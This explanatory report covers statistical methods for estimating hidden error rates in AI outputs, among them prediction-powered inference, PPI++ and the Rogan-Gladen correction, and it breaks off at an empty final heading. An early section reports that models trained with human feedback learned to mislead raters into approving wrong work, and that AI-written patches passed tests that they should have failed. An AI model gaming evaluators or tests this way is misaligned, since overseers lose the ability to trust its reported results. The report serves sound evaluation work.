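# Estimating hidden error rates from small gold-labeled audit samples

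## What hidden errors are and why a sample can measure them

AI systems produce far more work than experts can read, so the companies that train and evaluate them rely on cheap labels. These are fast, inexpensive and fallible verdicts, such as a crowd worker's rating, the result of an automated test suite, or a grade from a second AI model. A gold label comes from an expensive method, such as long review by a specialist, and people treat it as the truth. Most outputs get only a cheap label.

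A hidden error is an output that passes under the cheap label but would fail under the gold label. Nobody has a reason to recheck outputs that passed, so hidden errors accumulate unnoticed, and a model trained on the cheap labels learns that some bad work earns approval. A developer can still estimate how many hidden errors there are, often quite well, by getting gold labels for only a small random sample of outputs, called the audit sample.

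### How bad work gets a pass

Human raters can mistake convincing work for correct work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. After this training, evaluators approved more outputs, though the outputs were not necessarily more correct. Evaluators misjudged 31.3% of programs before the training and 45.7% after it. On question answering, with a task-specific reward, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. These rates include both correct outputs that evaluators rejected and wrong outputs that they approved. Evaluators also approved wrong outputs at a substantially higher rate after the training, and on question answering they more often did so with complete confidence.

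Automated tests can also pass work that contains errors. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding models, gives a model a real issue from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the model's patch. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three such projects review 296 AI-written patches much as they would review any contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Some patches did not fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some fell short on code quality. Whether badly written code that works counts as a hidden error depends on whether the gold label is meant to certify that the patch works or that a maintainer would accept it.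 A developer has to settle this before counting errors, because the same patches have a different hidden error rate under each standard.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in such tests. Sometimes they never run the code that the patch affects, and sometimes they run it but accept behavior that is only superficially correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches in its analysis went wrong by changing behavior beyond the core fix.

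For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 proofs that five AI models had written for 272 university-level mathematics problems, then had seven AI judges grade the same proofs. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%. The 22.5-point gap means that at least 22.5% of all the proofs were hidden errors, which the judge passed and the experts failed. Since the experts failed 32.3% of the proofs, the judge missed at least two-thirds of the bad ones. Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores more than the other judges that Gonzalez and colleagues single out, so its result is at the bad end of the range.

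### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model has produced 1,000,000 outputs, of which 60,000 are bad. A cheap judge flags 50,000 outputs as bad and is right about 48,000 of them. It therefore wrongly flags 2,000 good outputs and misses 12,000 bad ones among the 950,000 it did not flag.

| | Gold label: bad | Gold label: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap label: fail | 48,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
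| Cheap label: pass | 12,000 | 938,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 940,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 12,000 outputs in the lower left cell are the hidden errors. The 2,000 in the upper right are false alarms, which are good outputs that the cheap label marks as bad. Several rates can be calculated from these cells, and they are easy to confuse because the same 12,000 is divided by different totals.

| Rate | How to compute it | In the example |
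|---|---|---|
| Hidden error rate | hidden errors ÷ all outputs | 1.2% |
| Bad share of passes | hidden errors ÷ outputs the cheap label passes | 1.26% |
| Miss rate | hidden errors ÷ all bad outputs | 20% |
| Sensitivity | bad outputs the cheap label fails ÷ all bad outputs | 80% |
| Specificity | good outputs the cheap label passes ÷ all good outputs | 99.8% |
| Agreement | outputs with matching verdicts ÷ all outputs | 98.6% |
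| Net bias | cheap bad rate − true bad rate | −1.0 point |

The 1.26% matters most to people who receive the passed outputs, but the miss rate is a better measure of the judge's quality. This judge misses one bad output in five, which is not very good, even though it agrees with the gold labels 98.6% of the time. Agreement is that high mainly because good outputs are so common here and the judge labels nearly all of them correctly.

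Net bias needs the most care. The cheap judge reports that 5% of outputs are bad when the truth is 6%, an error of a single point. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula for what a cheap judge will report:

cheap bad rate = sensitivity × true bad rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true bad rate)

In the example, the judge flags 0.80 × 0.06 + 0.0021 × 0.94 = 0.048 + 0.002 = 5% of outputs. Subtracting the true bad rate of 6% gives the judge's net bias, which equals false alarms minus hidden errors as shares of all outputs, or 0.2% − 1.2% = −1.0 percentage point. The false alarms cancel some of the hidden errors in this difference. If the judge raised 12,000 false alarms instead of 2,000, it would flag 60,000 outputs, the true number of bad ones, and its net bias would be zero, but the 12,000 hidden errors would remain.

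The agreement rate does not determine the bias either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with the truth at a rate r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Their bias has the opposite sign from the one here, because their score counts good outputs rather than bad ones. In the example, the two labels disagree on 14,000 outputs. The net bias would be −1.4 points if all 14,000 were hidden errors and +1.4 points if all were false alarms. The proof treats the judge as a black box, so it covers crowd workers as well as AI judges.

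Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three inexpensive AI models to judge 1,000 proofs that humans had already graded, and tried several rules for combining the models' verdicts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an AI judge with human raters on a model's answers to legal questions. The proof counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports, with the human grades as gold labels.

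| Cheap judge | Agreement | Hidden errors per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Net bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, pass only if all three models pass (Grayzel) | 87.9% | 45 | 76 | +3.1 |
| Proofs, majority vote of the three (Grayzel) | 86.3% | 107 | 30 | −7.7 |
| Proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone (Grayzel) | 87.3% | 63 | 64 | +0.1 |
| Legal answers, one AI judge (*Beyond Case Law*) | 88.3% | 9 | 108 | +9.9 |

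The four agreement figures lie within two points of one another, but the number of hidden errors varies twelvefold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly fails about as many proofs as it wrongly passes. It fails 660 proofs and the human graders fail 659, so its overall bad rate is nearly exact, yet 63 of the 340 proofs it passes are bad, close to one in five. The legal judge passes very little bad work and instead tends to mark answers wrong when they are consistent with the facts but underspecified. The 1,000 proofs answer only about 30 problems, so another set of problems could shift these counts a good deal.

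OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests attached to a code change can cause false alarms by being too strict, because their writers meant them to validate that specific change and not every correct solution. When METR checked a small set of patches that had failed the tests, it found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on 1 of 27 issues. False alarms waste good work and can hide how many errors the judge misses, but they are easy to find because a developer only has to recheck what the judge flagged.

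### What a random sample can tell

In practice, the developer doesn't know the four numbers inside the two-by-two table. The cheap labels give only the totals on the right, 50,000 flagged and 950,000 passed. If a gold label takes a specialist half an hour, labeling all one million items would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Labeling a thousand would take one person about three months.

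How the thousand outputs are chosen matters a great deal. In the simplest design, a random number generator picks them from the whole pool, so every output has the same chance of selection regardless of its initial verdict or anyone's hunch. Rechecking only the flagged outputs would find the 2,000 false alarms but no hidden errors, since every hidden error is among the passes. Rechecking the outputs users complain about would find the errors that users notice, which may be a small and unrepresentative fraction of the total.

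A random sample of 1,000 outputs should have roughly the same mix as the pool, with about 938 good outputs that the judge passed, 48 bad ones that it caught, 2 false alarms and 12 hidden errors. The developer counts the hidden errors and divides by 1,000 to estimate the hidden error rate. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples of that size equals the true rate. The estimate from any one sample can still be off. With a true rate of 1.2%, about 95% of samples would contain between 6 and 19 hidden errors.

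The standard error measures the typical size of this scatter. For a yes-or-no quantity with true rate p and a sample of n, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here it is the square root of 0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000, or about 0.34 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval uses the scatter in sample counts to give a range for the unknown rate. A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.5% to 1.9%. It is rough when the count is small, because counts cannot fall below zero and scatter further upward than downward. An exact method finds the true rates compatible with a count of 12. If the true rate were about 0.6%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 12 or more hidden errors only one time in forty. If it were about 2.1%, the sample would contain 12 or fewer only one time in forty. The interval is therefore roughly 0.6% to 2.1%, or 6,000 to 21,000 hidden errors in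 the pool. The 95% means that if many developers ran such audits, about 95% of their intervals, or slightly more, would contain the true rate. An audit that finds no hidden errors still gives an upper bound on the rate.

The same thousand gold labels give a less precise estimate of the miss rate, because only about 60 of the sampled outputs are bad. If the judge misses 12 of those 60, the interval for its miss rate is roughly 11% to 32%.

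A pool of a million outputs hardly needs a larger sample than a pool of ten thousand. Each random draw has a 1.2% chance of landing on a hidden error whether the pool holds a million outputs or a hundred million, and the standard error for a sample of 1,000 is 0.34 points in both cases. Pool size matters only when the sample takes up a large part of the pool, because fewer outputs are then left unchecked. The standard error falls to 0.33 points with a pool of 10,000 and to 0.24 with a pool of 2,000. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, describe the adjustment for this, the finite population correction, which both surveys and experiments need when they use a large fraction of the population. Audits of AI outputs usually sample only a tiny fraction of the pool.

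A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Halving it takes four times as many gold labels, and 4,000 labels bring it to 0.17 points.

Cheap labels help define a hidden error, and they can also make an estimate from the same number of gold labels more precise. Prediction-powered inference, for example, averages many cheap labels and corrects that average by the net bias seen in the audit sample. The idea of combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones goes back to Jerzy Neyman, whom *Note on the Double Sampling Method* (Kono, 1950) credits with the first theory of double sampling with stratification, in 1938. At a conference in Washington, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox had asked him how to study what families spend, which took long interviews, with the help of their incomes, which were cheap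 to ask about. Neyman's answer, set out in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952), was to ask a large random sample of families about their incomes, group them by their replies, and interview a small random sample from each group.

He also worked out when double sampling is worse than spending the whole budget on expensive measurements. In one of his invented examples, the expensive measurement cost four times as much as the cheap one, and double sampling did slightly worse. When the ratio was forty to one and the population was the same, the expensive-only plan had a variance (the square of the standard error) more than 46% higher than double sampling. By 1970 statisticians had extended the design to the case in the two-by-two table, where a cheap device sometimes misclassifies items, an expensive one does not, and a random subsample goes through both.

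## Correcting the cheap average with a gold sample

A developer with a random audit sample of 1,000 outputs could report the gold bad rate in that sample and ignore the cheap labels on the other 999,000. In the running example, this gives 6%, plus or minus about 1.5 points. Using the cheap labels as well can halve that margin, even though the judge that produced them misses one bad output in five. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called PPI for short.

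### The correction step by step

The calculation starts with the cheap average over the whole pool. The judge flags 50,000 of 1,000,000 outputs, a bad rate of 5.0%. With a million verdicts, the sampling error is small, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 4.96% to 5.04%. The true rate of 6% is far outside that interval. Collecting more judge labels would narrow the interval without moving it toward the true rate.

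Next, the developer codes a bad verdict as 1 and a good one as 0, and subtracts the gold label from the cheap label for each of the 1,000 outputs that have both. The result is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a hidden error and 0 where the labels agree. If the sample has the expected mix, with 2 false alarms and 12 hidden errors, these differences add up to −10 and average −1.0 percentage point. This average is the net bias in the audit sample, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier.

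The last step is to subtract the net bias from the cheap average:

PPI estimate = cheap bad rate in the pool − average of (cheap − gold) in the audit sample

In the example, that is 5.0% − (−1.0%) = 6.0%.

The gold labels alone would also have given 6.0% here, because this sample happens to match the pool exactly. Suppose instead that the random draw included ten more bad outputs that the judge flags, raising the number of caught errors from 48 to 58. The gold bad rate in the sample would then be 7%, which is too high. But the judge has flagged 6% of the sample and only 5% of the pool, so the developer can tell that the sample contains too many flagged outputs. The judge's rate in the sample is still 1.0 point below the gold rate, so PPI still gives 6.0%. The judge's labels correct for chance variation in how many of the errors it catches end up in the sample.

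### Why the judge's quality does not matter for bias

If the pool's cheap bad rate is c and its true bad rate is t, the net bias over the pool is c − t. When the developer draws the audit sample at random, the gap in the sample also averages c − t over all the samples that could have been drawn. The PPI estimate subtracts this gap from c, so it averages c − (c − t) = t. The cheap rate cancels out, so this result holds however accurate the judge is.

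Extremely bad judges are good tests of the correction. A judge that passes everything reports a bad rate of 0%. Its gap from the gold labels in the audit sample is −6 points, so PPI gives 6%. A judge that fails every good output and passes every bad one reports 94%. Its gap is +88 points, so PPI again gives 6%.

The argument requires a random sample from the pool whose average the developer wants to correct. The developer must also finalize the judge before looking at the gold labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a prediction rule that is independent of the audit data, for instance one trained on other data. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until its labels match the 1,000 gold labels, then uses the same gold labels to measure the gap, the gap will be smaller in the sample than in the pool. The developer could use half of the gold labels to improve the judge and the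 other half for the correction, but should not use any label for both. The proof also assumes that the gold labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the estimate.

### The interval

PPI adds up two independent sources of scatter, one from the gap in the audit sample and one from the cheap average. With n audited outputs and N cheap labels, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

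1.96 × √( variance of (cheap − gold) / n + variance of cheap / N )

In the example, the cheap and gold labels differ on 1.4% of outputs, and the average difference is −1 point. The variance of the difference is 0.014 − 0.01², or 0.0139. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.37 points. The standard error of the cheap average is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000,000, or 0.02 points. Together they give a 95% margin of 0.73 points, so the interval runs from about 5.3% to 6.7%.

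With gold labels alone, the variance is that of the gold verdicts, 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the margin is 1.47 points. PPI gives a smaller margin because the gold labels are needed only to estimate the average disagreement between the judge and the experts, and the judge rarely disagrees with the experts.

The second variance term applies when the pool stands in for a longer stream, such as everything the model will produce in similar use. A developer who only wants the bad rate of this one pool knows its cheap average exactly, so the term drops out. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out this fixed-pool version separately. With a million cheap labels, the distinction makes no practical difference. With only 10,000, the margin for the stream would grow from 0.73 to 0.85 points.

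Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had gold answers. They hid most of the answers, computed intervals from the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. One dataset held 1,364,122 galaxy images classified by volunteers, and the target was the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Another held 1,596 parcels of Amazon rainforest, many of which people had visited to record deforestation. In every application, the interval from the machine's predictions alone missed the true value. The PPI intervals contained it and were narrower than the intervals from the gold labels alone. None of these applications involved an AI judge, which can be far less accurate than a good image classifier.

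### Turning down an uninformative judge

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If a judge flags outputs by coin flip, PPI remains unbiased, but subtracting the judge's labels only adds noise. With 1,000 gold labels, PPI's margin of error is 3.4 points, more than twice the margin from the gold labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ (lambda), on the cheap labels:

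PPI++ estimate = gold bad rate in the audit sample + λ × (cheap bad rate in the pool − cheap bad rate in the audit sample)

At λ = 0 the estimate is the gold rate alone, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI with the terms reordered. For the unlucky sample above, the formula gives 7% + λ × (5% − 6%), which is 7% at λ = 0 and 6% at λ = 1. Any weight that the developer fixes in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two cheap rates in the bracket are equal on average.

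The best weight is the one that gives the smallest variance:

λ = covariance of gold and cheap / ( (1 + n/N) × variance of cheap )

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail labels, the best weight is the gold bad rate among flagged outputs minus the gold bad rate among passed ones, apart from a small adjustment for n/N. In the example, 96% of flagged outputs and 1.3% of passed ones are bad, so the best weight is about 0.95. Using 0.95 instead of 1 barely changes the margin because this judge is informative. For the coin-flipping judge, flagged and passed outputs are bad equally often, so the best weight is zero and the developer uses only the gold labels.

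The weight can be negative. With the reversed judge, λ = −1 flips every verdict and recovers the bad rate almost perfectly. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) make the same point in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that an automatic score for machine translation can still reduce the variance when it is negatively correlated with human judgment. The scores need not use the same scale as the human ratings, since λ also converts between scales.

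Gao and colleagues prove that, at the best weight, the variance is never larger than with human labels alone. In practice, the developer has to estimate that weight from the audit sample. The error rate estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, and the variance guarantee holds only approximately. These problems are mostly limited to small samples.

An equivalent calculation needs no λ. The developer groups the outputs by cheap verdict, finds the gold bad rate within each group of the audit sample, and weights the two rates by the sizes of the groups in the pool. In the example, 5% × 96% + 95% × 1.26% = 4.8% + 1.2% = 6.0%. This is Neyman's plan for the family survey, with the cheap verdict in place of reported income. Chen and colleagues derive the same estimator from modern theory and prove that, in large samples, it matches PPI++ at the best weight. They also prove that no well-behaved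 estimator has a smaller variance unless it uses more information about each output than the pass-or-fail verdict.

### What PPI borrowed and what it added

For a plain average, PPI is the difference estimator from survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. A survey statistician often has a rough figure for every unit, such as a farm's acreage from an old register, and an accurate figure for only a few. The difference estimator averages the rough figures over all units, then adds the average of the accurate figure minus the rough one over the units that have both. Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman were already generalizing it in 1976.

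The other ancestor is the doubly robust estimator, from the study of missing data. To find the average of an outcome that is missing for some people, a statistician predicts it for everyone, then corrects the average prediction using the errors among people whose outcomes are known, weighting each error by the inverse of that person's chance of being observed. The estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the chances are right, hence the name. In an audit, the developer sets the chances and so knows them exactly, which means the estimate is right in large samples even if the predictions are badly wrong. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that, for an average, the doubly robust estimator with the machine's predictions plugged in is PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.999 in the running example.

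The 2023 work extended the correction beyond averages to give intervals for medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients, and any quantity that solves a convex optimization problem (one where every local minimum is a global minimum). It treats the machine as a black box and assumes nothing about its accuracy. It gives both the usual large-sample intervals and intervals that hold at any sample size, which the earlier work lacked. The original method had to test a grid of candidate values one by one to compute regression intervals, and PPI++ then made them practical to compute.

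The PPI++ paper also claims that survey methods handle only simple quantities and "do not use machine learning". The second claim is overstated, since the original PPI paper cites a 2017 review of survey estimation with modern prediction techniques. For a developer who only wants a bad rate, the statistical methods were available decades ago, and PPI mainly adds a clear procedure and free software.

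### The older route, through the judge's error rates

A different correction comes from medicine, where a screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests is not the share of sick people. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate the share of sick people from the share of positive tests. An AI judge is formally the same as a screening test, with bad outputs in place of sick people.

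The derivation begins with the earlier formula for what a cheap judge will report, rearranged so that the true bad rate appears only once:

cheap bad rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true bad rate

Solving for the true bad rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true bad rate = (cheap bad rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The developer estimates the two rates from the gold-labeled outputs. In the example, they are 0.80 and 0.9979. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.9979 − 1 = 0.0479 and the denominator is 0.7979, so the estimate is 6.0%, the same as from PPI.

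The denominator is Youden's J, the share of bad outputs that the judge flags minus the share of good outputs that it flags, here 80% − 0.2% = 79.8 points. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that flags good and bad outputs equally often has J = 0, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The standard error grows in proportion to 1/J. With a weak judge, small errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity cause large errors in the estimated bad rate.

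### What each correction assumes

PPI needs a random sample from the pool. Rogan-Gladen needs the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the audited outputs as on the pool, but the audited outputs can contain any proportion of bad ones.

Suppose the developer skips the random sample and uses a reference set of 500 good and 500 bad outputs that experts graded earlier. The judge flags 400 of the bad ones and 1 of the good ones, which is similar to its flag rates for bad and good outputs in the pool. The judge's bad rate in this set is 40.1% and the experts' is 50%, so plain PPI would add 9.9 points to the pool's 5% flag rate and estimate 14.9%, more than double the true rate. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.05 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.998 − 1), or 6.0%.

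Suppose the bad outputs in the reference set are blatant mistakes, and the judge flags 95% of them instead of 80%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is then 5.1%, so almost all of the correction disappears, and the developer can't tell from the calculation that anything is wrong. Reference sets tend to contain too many blatant mistakes because people fill them with errors that someone has already noticed.

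*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested what happens when the mix of good and bad cases changes but the judge's error rates do not. The absolute bias of Rogan-Gladen averaged less than 0.007 across all the shifts. The paper's own method, which uses gold labels to convert a judge's scores into expected gold scores, had a bias of −0.14 when positive cases made up 30% of the calibration data and +0.14 when they made up 70%. However, that method was considerably more precise for the same number of gold labels, even when J was well above zero.

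Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of the same correction for any number of categories. They tried it on images from an automated underwater camera at Woods Hole, where a model sorted plankton from other organic matter. They used gold labels for 421,238 images from 2013 to estimate the plankton count among 329,832 images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images. The corrected interval contained the count from the hand-labeled 2014 images, but the uncorrected interval did not.

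A sample drawn at random from the pool satisfies both assumptions because, apart from chance, the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in the sample as in the pool. The choice between the methods then depends on their precision. Both assumptions can fail when a correction estimated from one model's outputs is applied to another model.

### How the two compare on the same audit

The table gives 95% margins for the running example with 1,000 gold labels, calculated from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues. The weak judge, a second invented judge, flags 60% of bad outputs and 40% of good ones.

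| Method | Judge in the example (J = 0.80) | Weak judge (J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±1.47 points | ±1.47 points |
| PPI | ±0.73 | ±3.26 |
| PPI++ at the best weight | ±0.73 | ±1.47 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.84 | ±15.2 |

The corrections give similar results when the judge is good. When the judge is weak, Rogan-Gladen is useless, plain PPI does worse than using the gold sample alone, and PPI++ does no worse.

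Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering is general. When the audit sample is random, both samples are large and the judge is better than chance but not perfect, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ at its best weight has the lowest variance of the three.

They also ran simulations, each with 2,000 outputs. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, set the judge's sensitivity and specificity at 60%, 70% or 80%, and gave gold labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. They ran each setting 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals. In most settings, intervals based on the judge's raw average missed the truth far too often. All the corrected intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, but PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times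 as wide as those of PPI++. Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased at the smallest budget, 20 gold labels. When positives are rare, only two or three of those 20 outputs may be positive, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity.

The test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the winners. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes as gold labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. A user's vote would be a cheap label under this report's definitions, but any set of verdicts can serve as the truth when testing the statistics.

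Chen and colleagues report estimates of J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the judges were weak. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, the 90% interval from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. Plain PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and their coverage was close to the intended 90%.

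This is good evidence against using Rogan-Gladen with weak judges and small random audits, but much weaker evidence that the judges were worth using. The comparison omits an estimate from the gold labels alone. By the ordinary standard-error formula, 41 to 49 votes on a nearly even contest give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. With so few gold labels and such poor judges, counting the votes would have done about as well.

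Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when the audit sample and the pool differ, the case where Rogan-Gladen has an advantage. The conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* therefore describes calibration with gold labels as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labeling budget. A developer who can draw a random sample from the pool should use PPI++ or the equivalent grouping by verdict. Rogan-Gladen suits cases where the only gold labels come from outside the pool, the judge is good, and there is some reason to believe that its error rates carry over.

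### The corrected rate does not count hidden errors

PPI corrects only the net bias. The 6% in the example is the share of all outputs that are bad, including the 4.8% that the judge caught. The developer cannot tell from it that 1.2% of outputs are bad but passed the judge.

When a judge has 12,000 false alarms and 12,000 hidden errors, its net bias is zero. The gap between the judge and gold error rates in a typical audit sample is also zero, so PPI returns the judge's 6% rate unchanged. A developer who looks only at the size of the correction would conclude that the judge is excellent. The only sign of the problem in the PPI result is a wider margin of error, 0.96 points instead of 0.73, because the judge and gold labels now disagree on 24 outputs in a thousand instead of 14.

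The developer therefore has to count hidden errors separately in the audit sample and compute a separate interval for their rate. Subtracting the caught errors from the corrected bad rate also gives an estimate, 6.0% − 4.8% = 1.2%, but it uses the same 1,000 gold labels and is no more precise.

Cheap labels do little to make the hidden error rate more precise, because they only account for errors the judge catches. The standard error of the hidden error rate is 0.34 points and that of the PPI estimate is 0.37, so nearly all the uncertainty left after the correction comes from hidden errors. Reducing it takes more gold labels on outputs that passed, or a cheap signal that separates the bad passes from the good ones.

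## How many gold labels the cheap ones can replace

In the running example, the judge's million verdicts cut the margin on the overall bad rate from 1.47 points to 0.73. Reaching that margin with gold labels alone would take about 4,000 of them instead of 1,000. The same verdicts barely narrowed the margin on the hidden error rate. Both results follow from how strongly the cheap labels correlate with the quantity the developer wants to estimate.

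### The correlation rule

When the pool is much larger than the audit sample, the variance of the PPI++ estimate from n gold labels is

(variance of gold + λ² × variance of cheap − 2λ × covariance of gold and cheap) / n

The best weight λ is then the covariance divided by the variance of the cheap labels. Putting that weight into the formula leaves

(variance of gold − covariance² / variance of cheap) / n

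The squared correlation, ρ², is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The last expression therefore equals

(1 − ρ²) × variance of gold / n

The variance with PPI++ is 1 − ρ² times the variance with gold labels alone, so PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many gold labels to reach the same precision. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen and colleagues recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning a study. A ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of gold labels needed, and a ρ² of 0.9 reduces it by up to 90%.

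In the running example, 4.8% of outputs are bad according to both labels, so the covariance is 0.048 − 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.045. The variances are 0.0564 for gold and 0.0475 for cheap, so ρ² is 0.045² / (0.0564 × 0.0475), or about 0.76. With the cheap labels, one gold label therefore gives about as much precision as 1 / (1 − 0.76), or about four, gold labels alone.

No unbiased method that uses only the pass-or-fail verdicts can beat this limit. Adding cheap labels cannot raise it, but a developer with too few will not reach it. For estimating the bad rate of a longer stream of outputs, 1,000 gold labels combined with the cheap ones are about as precise as 4,100 gold labels alone when the pool holds a million outputs, 3,100 when it holds 10,000 and 1,600 when it holds 2,000.

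The miss rate also limits how many gold labels a judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues show that, for any judge at least as good as chance, ρ² cannot exceed the judge's sensitivity. The judge in the example catches 80% of bad outputs, so even with no false alarms, one gold label combined with the judge's labels could replace at most five gold labels used alone. In general, the maximum is one divided by the miss rate.

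A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge can replace any gold labels. If 6% of outputs are bad and a judge flags a random 6%, it agrees with the gold labels 88.7% of the time and has no net bias. But its verdicts are unrelated to which outputs are bad, so ρ² is zero.

Savings also shrink as bad outputs become rarer. The table keeps the example judge's sensitivity and specificity and changes only the true bad rate.

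| True bad rate | ρ² | Work done by one gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.76 | 4.1 labels |
| 0.6% | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 1.3 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes as bad outputs become rarer, so at a bad rate of 0.1%, almost three-quarters of the flagged outputs are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. That correction beats human labels alone only under some conditions, and its advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%.

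### Savings in practice

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on three medical datasets. They calculated how many gold labels a study needs, with and without a model's predictions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size.

| Quantity | Source of cheap labels | ρ² | Gold labels alone | Gold labels with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of two pancreatic cell types | Activity of one gene | 0.97 | 785 | 325 |
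| Shares of two pancreatic cell types | Identity of the donor | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Average blood pressure | Age, sex, race and body measurements | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images with melanoma | Image model | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

With a ρ² of 0.97, the rule of thumb would predict about 24 gold labels for the cell study instead of 325. The pool had only 500 cells without gold labels, too few to achieve most of the possible saving. The melanoma result is the closest to an audit for hidden errors, because only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. The model ranked a melanoma above a harmless image 83% of the time, but its predictions saved only 3% of the gold labels.

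*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used an AI judge to help estimate Precision@4, the share of the top four search results that are relevant. With 30 human-labeled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, a 38% drop in variance. Reaching the same standard error with human labels alone would take about 48 queries.

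The judgments cost $946, or about $50 for each gold-labeled query they replaced. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, reduced the standard error to 3.86 for $79, or about $8 per query replaced. Divekar also found that 3,000 judged queries worked nearly as well as 60,000, so nearly the same gain could have cost about a twentieth as much. If specialists charge less than these amounts per query, buying more gold labels would be cheaper.

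*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to estimate how many human labels a judge can save. The savings depend on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With the judge's labels added, each human label was equivalent to about 1.5 human labels alone when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. At 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%. Arawjo advises researchers to aim for at least 0.4 and to drop a judge that falls below 0.2. For pass-or-fail labels, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.6. Researchers conventionally treat that kappa as the threshold for "substantial" agreement, but a judge at that level saves only about a third of the human labels.

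### The factor-two limit

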